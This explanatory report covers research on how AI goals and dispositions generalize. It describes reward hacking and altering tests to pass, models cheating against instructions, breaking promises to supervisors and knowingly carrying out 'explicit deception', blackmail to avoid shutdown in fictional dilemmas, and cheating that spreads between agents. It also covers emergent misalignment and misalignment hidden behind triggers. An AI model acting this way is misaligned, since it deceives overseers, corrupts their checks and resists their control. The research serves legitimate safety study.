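If levels that separate the goal from its proxy are rare, designers can try to train the agent on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a way to do this without knowing the proxy in advance. Their method uses regret, the reward the best possible agent would earn in a level minus the reward the actual agent earns. In minimax regret training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce it. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary should choose those levels.

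They prove one theorem about ordinary training and one about minimax regret. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour. An agent that pursues the proxy in those levels loses at most 1 unit of reward in each, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can therefore stop with this agent. After deployment, such levels may make up a larger share β. If the agent loses more than C in each of them by pursuing the proxy, its average loss exceeds βC.

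The minimax regret, or lowest possible worst-case regret, is zero because the agent can see which level it is in, so one agent could in principle behave optimally in every level. An agent within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use.

For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5. Ordinary training could accept an agent that loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in use. An agent trained to within 0.02 of the minimax optimum would lose at most 0.02 in use.

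The guarantee assumes that the adversary can choose any level the agent will meet in use, and that the reward is correct in all of them. A correct reward is easy to specify for cheese in a maze, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in rare situations. The adversary must also find the worst levels, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of this. The theorem about ordinary training shows only that an agent with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal, not that training will produce one.

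The researchers tested practical versions on three maze games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that separated the goal from the proxy between 0.001% and 10%, and also tried zero. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the two in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game.

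Regret-based training usually needed fewer levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. One method, prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the stored levels to create new ones. In the corner game, both learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best possible score for each level, it did well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. When the original training set had none, it succeeded only if its changes could create them.

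Calculating the best possible score requires solving each level, which is rarely practical outside simple games. The realistic versions instead used the highest score the agent had achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so its best past score there was low, which made its estimated regret low too. The adversary therefore passed over the levels from which the agent had most to learn.

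## How do trained dispositions of language models generalize?

Training data can be consistent with more than one disposition in a language model, just as the coin levels were consistent with more than one goal in the game agent. Suppose developers fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further on a smaller set of examples, and every example answers a programming request with insecure code. The model could learn to write insecure code or, more broadly, to harm the user, and both dispositions fit the examples. Only its behavior on other subjects can show which one it learned. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some dispositions spread far beyond the subject of the training data, while others barely extended past the training tasks.

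### From insecure code to hostile answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models did so, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training data contained secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depends on whether the person asking for the code wanted the flaws, as well as on the code itself.

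Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. A model could learn to give bad medical advice and remain harmless on everything else, so a narrow disposition also fits the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training tends to produce the broad disposition instead. For comparison, they created a narrowly misaligned model by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning it reached a lower loss on the training data for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, meaning its loss rose less when the researchers disturbed the weights.

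This measures an inductive bias directly rather than inferring it from what the model learned. The network can learn the narrow disposition, but it needs a larger change to fit the same examples equally well, and nothing in ordinary training favors that larger change.

### How far the misalignment reaches

Even this broad disposition does not generalize to all questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether it weakens as questions become less like the training data. They fine-tuned several open models on the kinds of data above, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 questions from real chatbot conversations. Another language model scored each answer for evilness from 0 to 100.

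The researchers measured how far each question was from the training data using the original model, before any harmful training. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) for that question and compared them with the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil for questions farther from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfectly consistent decline. It was only −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

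These figures describe groups of questions better than single questions, because each data point averages up to 20 questions. The correlations come from the network layer where they were strongest. In three of the four datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer, so open-endedness may explain part of the correlation. This objection doesn't apply to the insecure code dataset, where distance and open-endedness were not strongly related.

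The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks in which a function returns the advice, and insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for tips. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational ones. The test questions were also conversational, so the conversational training data resembled them more closely.

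Li and colleagues also dispute a common explanation, that such training switches on a single "evil" character. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared almost the same misalignment direction, a pattern in the activations that can be removed to make the model behave better. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means no similarity. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

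So different datasets can produce different kinds of misalignment, and the advantage Soligo and colleagues measured for the broad solution may also depend on the data.

Distance from the training data also fails to predict the effects of small changes to a question. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a question, the average evilness score varied by 52 to 74 points across the altered versions, although the question's meaning had hardly changed. These swings had almost no correlation with distance. A direction fitted to the model's earlier evilness scores predicted the swings moderately well, but fitting it requires testing the misaligned model first.

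### Reward hacking and the framing of the data

Developers are unlikely to train a model on deliberately harmful advice, but they may accidentally reward cheating. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned such tricks in the programming environments Anthropic uses to train its models. The models also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

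Outsiders couldn't check this on Anthropic's models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train four models on hard programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use the loopholes under most training settings.

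The wider misalignment was uneven. In another version of the experiment, models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt. Only two of the four models then learned to cheat. Each was trained twice, and their overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One test accounted for most of the misalignment. In the worst run, the model framed a colleague in 65% of cases, but its rates on the three other tests listed were between 2.5% and 5.5%.

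Some of the misalignment didn't come from cheating. Training on the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, and for one model the control runs without loopholes also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The reproduction supports the claim that learning to cheat can lead to other kinds of misconduct, but not that it reliably does.

Permitting reward hacking in the training prompt can limit how far misalignment spreads. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding a statement to the training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated, but they showed much less of the wider misalignment. As with the educational code, the new context changed what the same behavior implied. Exploiting a loophole against instructions fits "ignore what people want", but if the prompt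 allows it, the same act fits "follow the instructions" just as well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy as a partial mitigation that can still lead to undesirable generalization. It cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, in which case a test without the trigger would miss it.

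### Good conduct that stays where it was taught

Good conduct can also fail to spread as far as developers want. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models acting as an AI agent blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to shut the agent down and finding emails that revealed his affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this conduct in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas the dilemmas required the model to act on its own and use tools such as email. The paper suggests that in unfamiliar settings like these, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved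 worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

The researchers first tried training Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. They then varied the data and measured how often the model misbehaved in three test dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
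|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with such responses | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of correct behaviour alone made little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. The result in the last row is more surprising, because the training data contained only conversations, and the user was the one with the dilemma.

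The models in the last two rows scored the same on the test dilemmas but weren't equally safe elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misalignment on this audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Those two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

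Training directly on a test therefore has only a narrow benefit and also makes the remaining problem harder to detect. The blackmail rate had been a sign of a wider problem, most of which remained after such training removed that sign.

Kutasov and colleagues believe that the advice data worked because it taught the reasons for good conduct. In the last stage of building the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that rewriting, training on the advice data left misconduct at 19%, little better than no extra training. Switching from action to advice was evidently not enough, and most of the improvement came from the content of the answers. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons were the cause. The researchers say they can't fully explain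 several of their findings.

Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. In one series of experiments, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the text targeted the test dilemmas. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they hadn't simply memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character the documents described.

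Even irrelevant variety in the training data helped. The researchers took ordinary conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, and added longer, more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model had no use for. Trained on these conversations, the model learned to behave well in the test dilemmas slightly but significantly faster. Like the results of Li and colleagues, this suggests that models tie dispositions partly to the form of the training data, such as whether tools are present.

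All these results come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly the small and mid-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### How reinforcement learning selects dispositions

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, a grader scores its answers to produce the reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this training to selection, in which a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. How common a pattern becomes therefore depends on how common it was at the start and how well the resulting answers score.

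*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula. Its developers found that a model's behaviours before reinforcement learning helped to predict those afterwards, but that their frequency could change dramatically. Predictions improved when they also accounted for the score. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the attempts, and those attempts beat the average by Ā (after scaling), one round of training raises the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it, by

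change in log-weight = constant · π · Ā

Suppose that attempts in which the model thinks about its grader score 0.3 points higher than the others on average. Leaving out the scaling, their advantage over the overall average is 0.3 · (1 − π), because they are part of that average themselves. The push towards the behaviour is then proportional to 0.3 · π · (1 − π):

| Share of attempts with the behaviour | Push per round |
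|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.075 |

A rare behaviour therefore grows slowly at first, even if it pays, and one that never occurs can't grow at all.

The product π · Ā is also the covariance between showing the behaviour and earning reward, a measure of how much the two vary together. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, relates the change in a trait to this kind of covariance. It implies that a trait can spread even if it isn't rewarded directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but a separate trait became more common if it was positively correlated with quality and less common if the correlation was negative. A confident tone could spread in the same way if a model's better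 answers happened to sound confident.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer who sees a bad trait spreading could then address the pressure behind it instead of only penalising the trait where it appears.

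A reward-seeking model works out what its grader wants and delivers it, a strategy that can work on many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose every task has its own trick that scores well, and reward-seeking scores equally well on every task but is much rarer at the start. In 100 rounds on a single task, training reinforces the trick and reward-seeking equally often, so the trick keeps its lead. If the 100 rounds cover 100 different tasks, each trick is reinforced in only one round, while reward-seeking can be reinforced in all 100. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a mathematical toy model, where enough task variety made reward-seeking dominant however rare it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the variety needed by about the same factor.

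Making training more varied, as is usually advised, may favour reward-seeking even as it eliminates other proxies. Moving the coin in a few levels was enough to expose "run right" as the wrong goal, because an agent that ran right then earned less reward. A reward-seeker doesn't lose reward when the tasks change, so the proposed remedy works only if the extra data reward something a reward-seeker wouldn't do.

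### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether reward-seeking grows during the training of a large model. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a model disposed to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

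Their solution was to change the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

share of double quotes if the grader prefers them − share of double quotes if users prefer them

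A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so they gave the model no AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model rather than stating them in a prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, possibly because the original model already did.

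The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the company's leadership, the gaps changed much less. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that later models just respond more to whatever the documents contain. The rise was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others, including realistic agent tasks.

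Højmark and colleagues then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can complete the assignment only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
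| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise at about the same high rate before reading any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate, which means the model's honest behaviour depended on a belief about grading. This result gives no reason to expect the model to stay honest if it concluded that nobody was grading honesty. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, produced the same pattern.

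A model's conduct also did not always match its judgement of an action. In one run, which the researchers selected as an example, the late model noted in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

Training that rewards cheating strengthened the tendency. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than a few tricks.

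The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family, measured mostly on short tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so finding no gap on a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs. Within those limits, the result agrees with the selection account, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety, because the study compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

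### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's tendencies can also change without training, when it works alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code couldn't pass. The agent could be honest and submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could dishonestly break the instructions by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

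Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied between models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
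| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna is far above its 7% when working alone, probably because of a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record but didn't receive the sentence.

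Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But one model's resistance to cheating doesn't show that the developer's other models resist it too. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows the agent a method that works. The sentence about acceptance supports the permission explanation, since it raised cheating without showing any cheat. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had later reversed the acceptance. This also supports the permission explanation, but 68% is still high, which fits the method explanation. In a third experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and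 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. If the method matters, the rate among single agents may be low partly because they didn't think of a cheat, and not only because they were unwilling to use one.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record, but only within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Since the weights never changed, this is what one would expect if the disposition came from the text in the agent's context.

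Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no work marked as accepted. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12% after three rounds. In teams, warnings worked less well once a cheat had been marked as accepted. Despite a warning, 82% of agents then cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

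Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. It is less clear how strongly cheating spreads outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents picked up exploits from a shared message board. The agents probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have helped agents that were inclined to cheat anyway. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

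## Does the comparison between physics surrogates and learned goals hold?

No study appears to have tested directly whether the way networks extrapolate in physics predicts how learned goals generalize. The inference is by analogy, since surrogates and AI agents are alike in some respects, and what happens to surrogates beyond their training data may also happen to goals. The strength of the analogy depends on why surrogates fail. If the cause affects anything learned from examples, it should affect goals too. If it is specific to waves or fluids, the failures are not evidence about goals.

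### Where the two cases are alike

Underdetermination applies fully to learned goals, because the argument with the two polynomials relied only on the fact that many rules fit a finite set of examples, not on any physics. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Developers mostly pursue alignment by shaping the training data, but two networks can perform equally well on that data, compute their outputs in different ways and behave differently on other inputs.

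Li, Wichers and colleagues showed this with values in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They first trained each language model on synthetic documents about a different specification of how the model should behave, then gave all the models identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could adopt different values, depending on the documents. Underdetermination makes a wrong goal possible, but we can't infer from it how likely one is.

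If the rules that two models might have learned give the same answers in training, their training scores can't show which model is more robust. This applies to any learner, and there are examples from both physics surrogates and learned goals. Shi's U-Net more than halved its error at the training Reynolds number without improving at ten times that number. Two of the models Kutasov and colleagues trained misbehaved in about 1% of the test dilemmas, but one did better than the other on a wider audit. Accuracy and robustness can still go together, as they did for the FNO on several equations, so a developer can conclude only that a good score isn't enough to establish robustness.

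Outside the training data, a model's behavior depends on the learner's inductive bias. For simple networks, researchers can sometimes derive the effects of this bias in advance, as with ReLU networks, which extrapolate in straight lines. For language models, they have mostly measured the effects after training. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning had different side effects on a model's other traits, even when both targeted the same trait. The analogy therefore supports the claim that inductive bias matters, but it doesn't help predict which dispositions a model will acquire, such as whether a chatbot will be honest.

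A language model's bias also comes largely from earlier training, so developers can try to change it. Li, Wichers and colleagues used their documents to substantially reduce misconduct by AI agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI changed the model's behaviour close to the training distribution, but the effect faded further away and didn't carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. These results are early, and OpenAI still hopes that other versions will do better, but they show that training meant to control generalization can fail to generalize.

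Varied training data helps when it covers the dimension that changes after training. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped a weather model forecast strong cyclones, but training on mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure did not. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels made game agents far more likely to pursue it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes the same approach for ethical judgement, using more types of decision and more contexts. The decisions could include whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the chance arose.

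It is hard to know which dimensions an AI agent's training should cover. Shifts in physics mostly involve a few, such as parameters and boundary conditions, but nobody has a comparable list for the situations an agent might meet. Varied training may also favour reward-seeking, which scores well on any task with a grader. Surrogates have no equivalent, because they can't look for clues about what their loss function rewards.

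### Simple rules that are slightly wrong

A network may learn the wrong rule even when the data favour the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain this with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose that one solution is simple but slightly wrong on the training data, and another is complex but right. Bayesian inference (which weighs every possible setting of the network's weights by how well it fits) favours the simple solution at first, because many more settings produce nearly the same behaviour. After n training examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

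Δλ · log n − Δℓ · n

Here Δℓ is the extra loss per example from using the simple solution, and Δλ is the extra complexity of the right one. The complexity term grows only as log n, while the loss term grows in proportion to n, so the right solution is favored once n / log n exceeds Δλ/Δℓ.

To see what this implies, let Δλ be 5 and suppose that the simple rule costs one unit of loss on each example that contradicts it and nothing on the others:

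| Share of examples that contradict the simple rule | Examples needed before the right rule wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 280 |
| 1% | about 4,200 |
| 0.1% | about 55,000 |
| None | the simple rule always wins |

The last row is the original coin experiment. The other rows may help explain why the maze agent kept heading for the corner after the cheese began to move around.

The formula is an approximation for large n, and it describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence that real training behaves similarly. In a study by Carroll and colleagues (2025), small transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training examples. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which rule is simpler.

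Researchers disagree about whether human values are simpler to learn than a shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that following human values requires many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, so a shortcut that complies on most training inputs may well be simpler. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the opposite hope, that if human feedback comes close to rewarding the intended behaviour, the simplest way to fit it may be to adopt that behaviour without the raters' mistakes. In support, it cites Rahaman and colleagues' work on spectral bias, along with experiments in which strong models corrected errors in the feedback they got from weaker ones.

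Rahaman and colleagues' digit experiment suggests a limit to this hope, because low-frequency noise harmed their network while high-frequency noise hardly affected it. By analogy, training might filter out raters' random slips but not their consistent errors. If raters regularly prefer flattering answers, flattery is also a simple pattern, so a bias toward simple patterns would not filter it out. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise describes this bias as usually helpful but harmful in some tasks, including shortcut learning, where a network relies on a superficial cue.

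### Losing competence and keeping it

The failures of physics surrogates and the game agents may have little in common. A surrogate usually gets worse at its only task outside its training range, while the game agents kept their skills but used them for the wrong purpose. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes this combination of retained skill and wrong purpose as the most direct evidence that AI systems can form goals nobody gave them.

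The best reply is that some surrogates also fail selectively. The weather models trained without strong cyclones got the storms' strength wrong but not their paths, and GraphCast, trained on capped rainfall, got only the Dubai storm's rain wrong. In both cases, most of what the network had learned still worked, but one part followed a rule that fit the training data and not the new storm.

Even so, a surrogate doesn't act on its errors. A bad forecast does no damage until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can work around obstacles to reach it. Such an agent may also run flawlessly to the wrong place, a failure with no equivalent of an FNO's 47% error at a new Reynolds number. The error rates of surrogates therefore can't be used to estimate how often goals will misgeneralize or how much harm would follow.

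Identifying which wrong goal an agent has learned is also harder than measuring a surrogate's error. The test with the passable end wall showed that the coin agent was running to the right, not to a particular place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent, naturally enough, as ignoring the moved coin and going to the coin's original location.

### Do capabilities or alignment generalize further?

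Physics supplies a right answer in every new situation, but goals seem to have no such outside reference. This difference is central to a long dispute in AI safety. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) wrote that capabilities generalize better than alignment and called this one of the most central technical challenges. On this view, an AI system that starts to do well far outside its training will keep its skills, but not necessarily its good behaviour.

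The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq gives reasons for this view in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026). The first is that general skill lowers the loss in nearly every training environment. These environments are never quite what their designers think, because they contain wrong labels, bugs and strategies that nobody considered. But if someone means to train a model on weather records and accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia, the model still learns something. Even a model that cheats its grader may become cleverer by doing so.

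Alignment requires a model to learn the specific goal its designers intended, and training may not favor that goal. For example, human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, so a sincere model wouldn't get the best score. Bushnaq argues that the simplest algorithm that fits such training would contain a good description of the world, because the world is in a sense simple, but would probably not have the goal the designers intended. If so, a stronger preference for simplicity wouldn't solve the problem, because the intended goal isn't the one that fits the feedback best.

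Bushnaq's second reason is that capable agents correct their own mistakes. Suppose a model has learned from a quirk in its data that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the result conflicts with other calculations or the code fails, and the model can track down the error. Now suppose flawed training has made a model want both to be nice and to make people dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire, but no failed calculation shows that the desire is a mistake, so whether the model tries to remove it depends on what it already wants. A model might want to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that wish reliably.

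Physics surrogates are pure capability, trained on correct answers, yet they often generalize badly. When an FNO gives a wrong answer for a new plate, it gets no error signal and has no way to look for one. In this respect a trained surrogate resembles a goal in Bushnaq's account more than it resembles a skill. Zhu and colleagues supplied the missing signal by training their DeepONet further on the equation for each new input, and its predictions improved greatly. The physics evidence supports Bushnaq's mechanism, correction by the outside world, but not the broader claim that capabilities generalize well by default. It also suggests that the best remedy for surrogates isn't available for goals, which have no equation to check against.

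### The case that alignment generalizes further

Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The argument starts from the idea that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, and it draws on several kinds of evidence:

- Reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, are often small additions to a much larger model and still work well. Language models also judge ethical questions about as well as people do.
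- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such simple remedy.
- In mathematics, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.
- People are far better at criticising outcomes than at producing them, and most human problems don't come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
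- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

Millidge adds that language models learn human values as part of learning about the world, since people discuss their values constantly.

The classifiers of Kang, Setlur and colleagues lend some support to the point about caution, because they tended to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial inputs were an exception. Millidge similarly concedes that a capable system optimising against a weaker reward model may find outcomes that score well without being good. Millidge's post also leaves open which values to instil and exactly how training would instil them.

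Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, compares the optimists' and pessimists' positions and finds that they partly answer different questions. The optimists point out that people have preferences about things nobody can do yet. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against it. If an AI system is robustly motivated to respect such preferences, they argue, that motivation can guide it well beyond its current abilities. The pessimists doubt that the motivation will be robust enough, because a system that keeps learning on its own will come up with new ideas and options that repeatedly change its situation. A motivation that was good enough at the start may not survive these changes.

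Byrnes leans towards the pessimists. When people use AI models now, a human is involved at almost every step and can state new preferences as new options appear. Byrnes thinks this explains much of the optimism, and expects human involvement to decrease as systems become more autonomous. A loose parallel in physics is a rollout that drifts outside the training distribution. The parallel is weakened by a difference in cause, since a surrogate drifts because its errors accumulate, whereas an agent could reach unfamiliar situations by doing its job well.

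The disagreement shrinks if we separate recognising good conduct from choosing it. Millidge's evidence is mostly about recognition, where it is fairly convincing. It gives less reason to expect a model to act on its judgement. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a late snapshot of o3 described its own plan as deception and then carried it out. Bushnaq's argument explains why a flawed goal might persist, but not how badly flawed goals are to begin with. Results from the experiments on language models were mixed, since training on ethical advice carried over to quite different situations while other alignment training barely did.

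### Living without a right answer

Mathematics, unlike most tasks, has an outside reference. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker measures exactly what people want. A self-driving car, by contrast, should be safe and comfortable, and imitating human drivers is only a rough substitute for that goal. A network can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more precisely while it gets worse at rare hazards.

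Their proposal is to replace the single criterion with a large collection of specific requirements. Each has its own loss, its own distribution of situations and a threshold τ for acceptable performance. The quantity to minimise is

probability, over randomly drawn requirements, that (average loss on the requirement) > τ

Better lane-keeping then can't make up for failing the hazard requirement. Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others, so alignment depends on whether the system generalizes to requirements it hasn't encountered.

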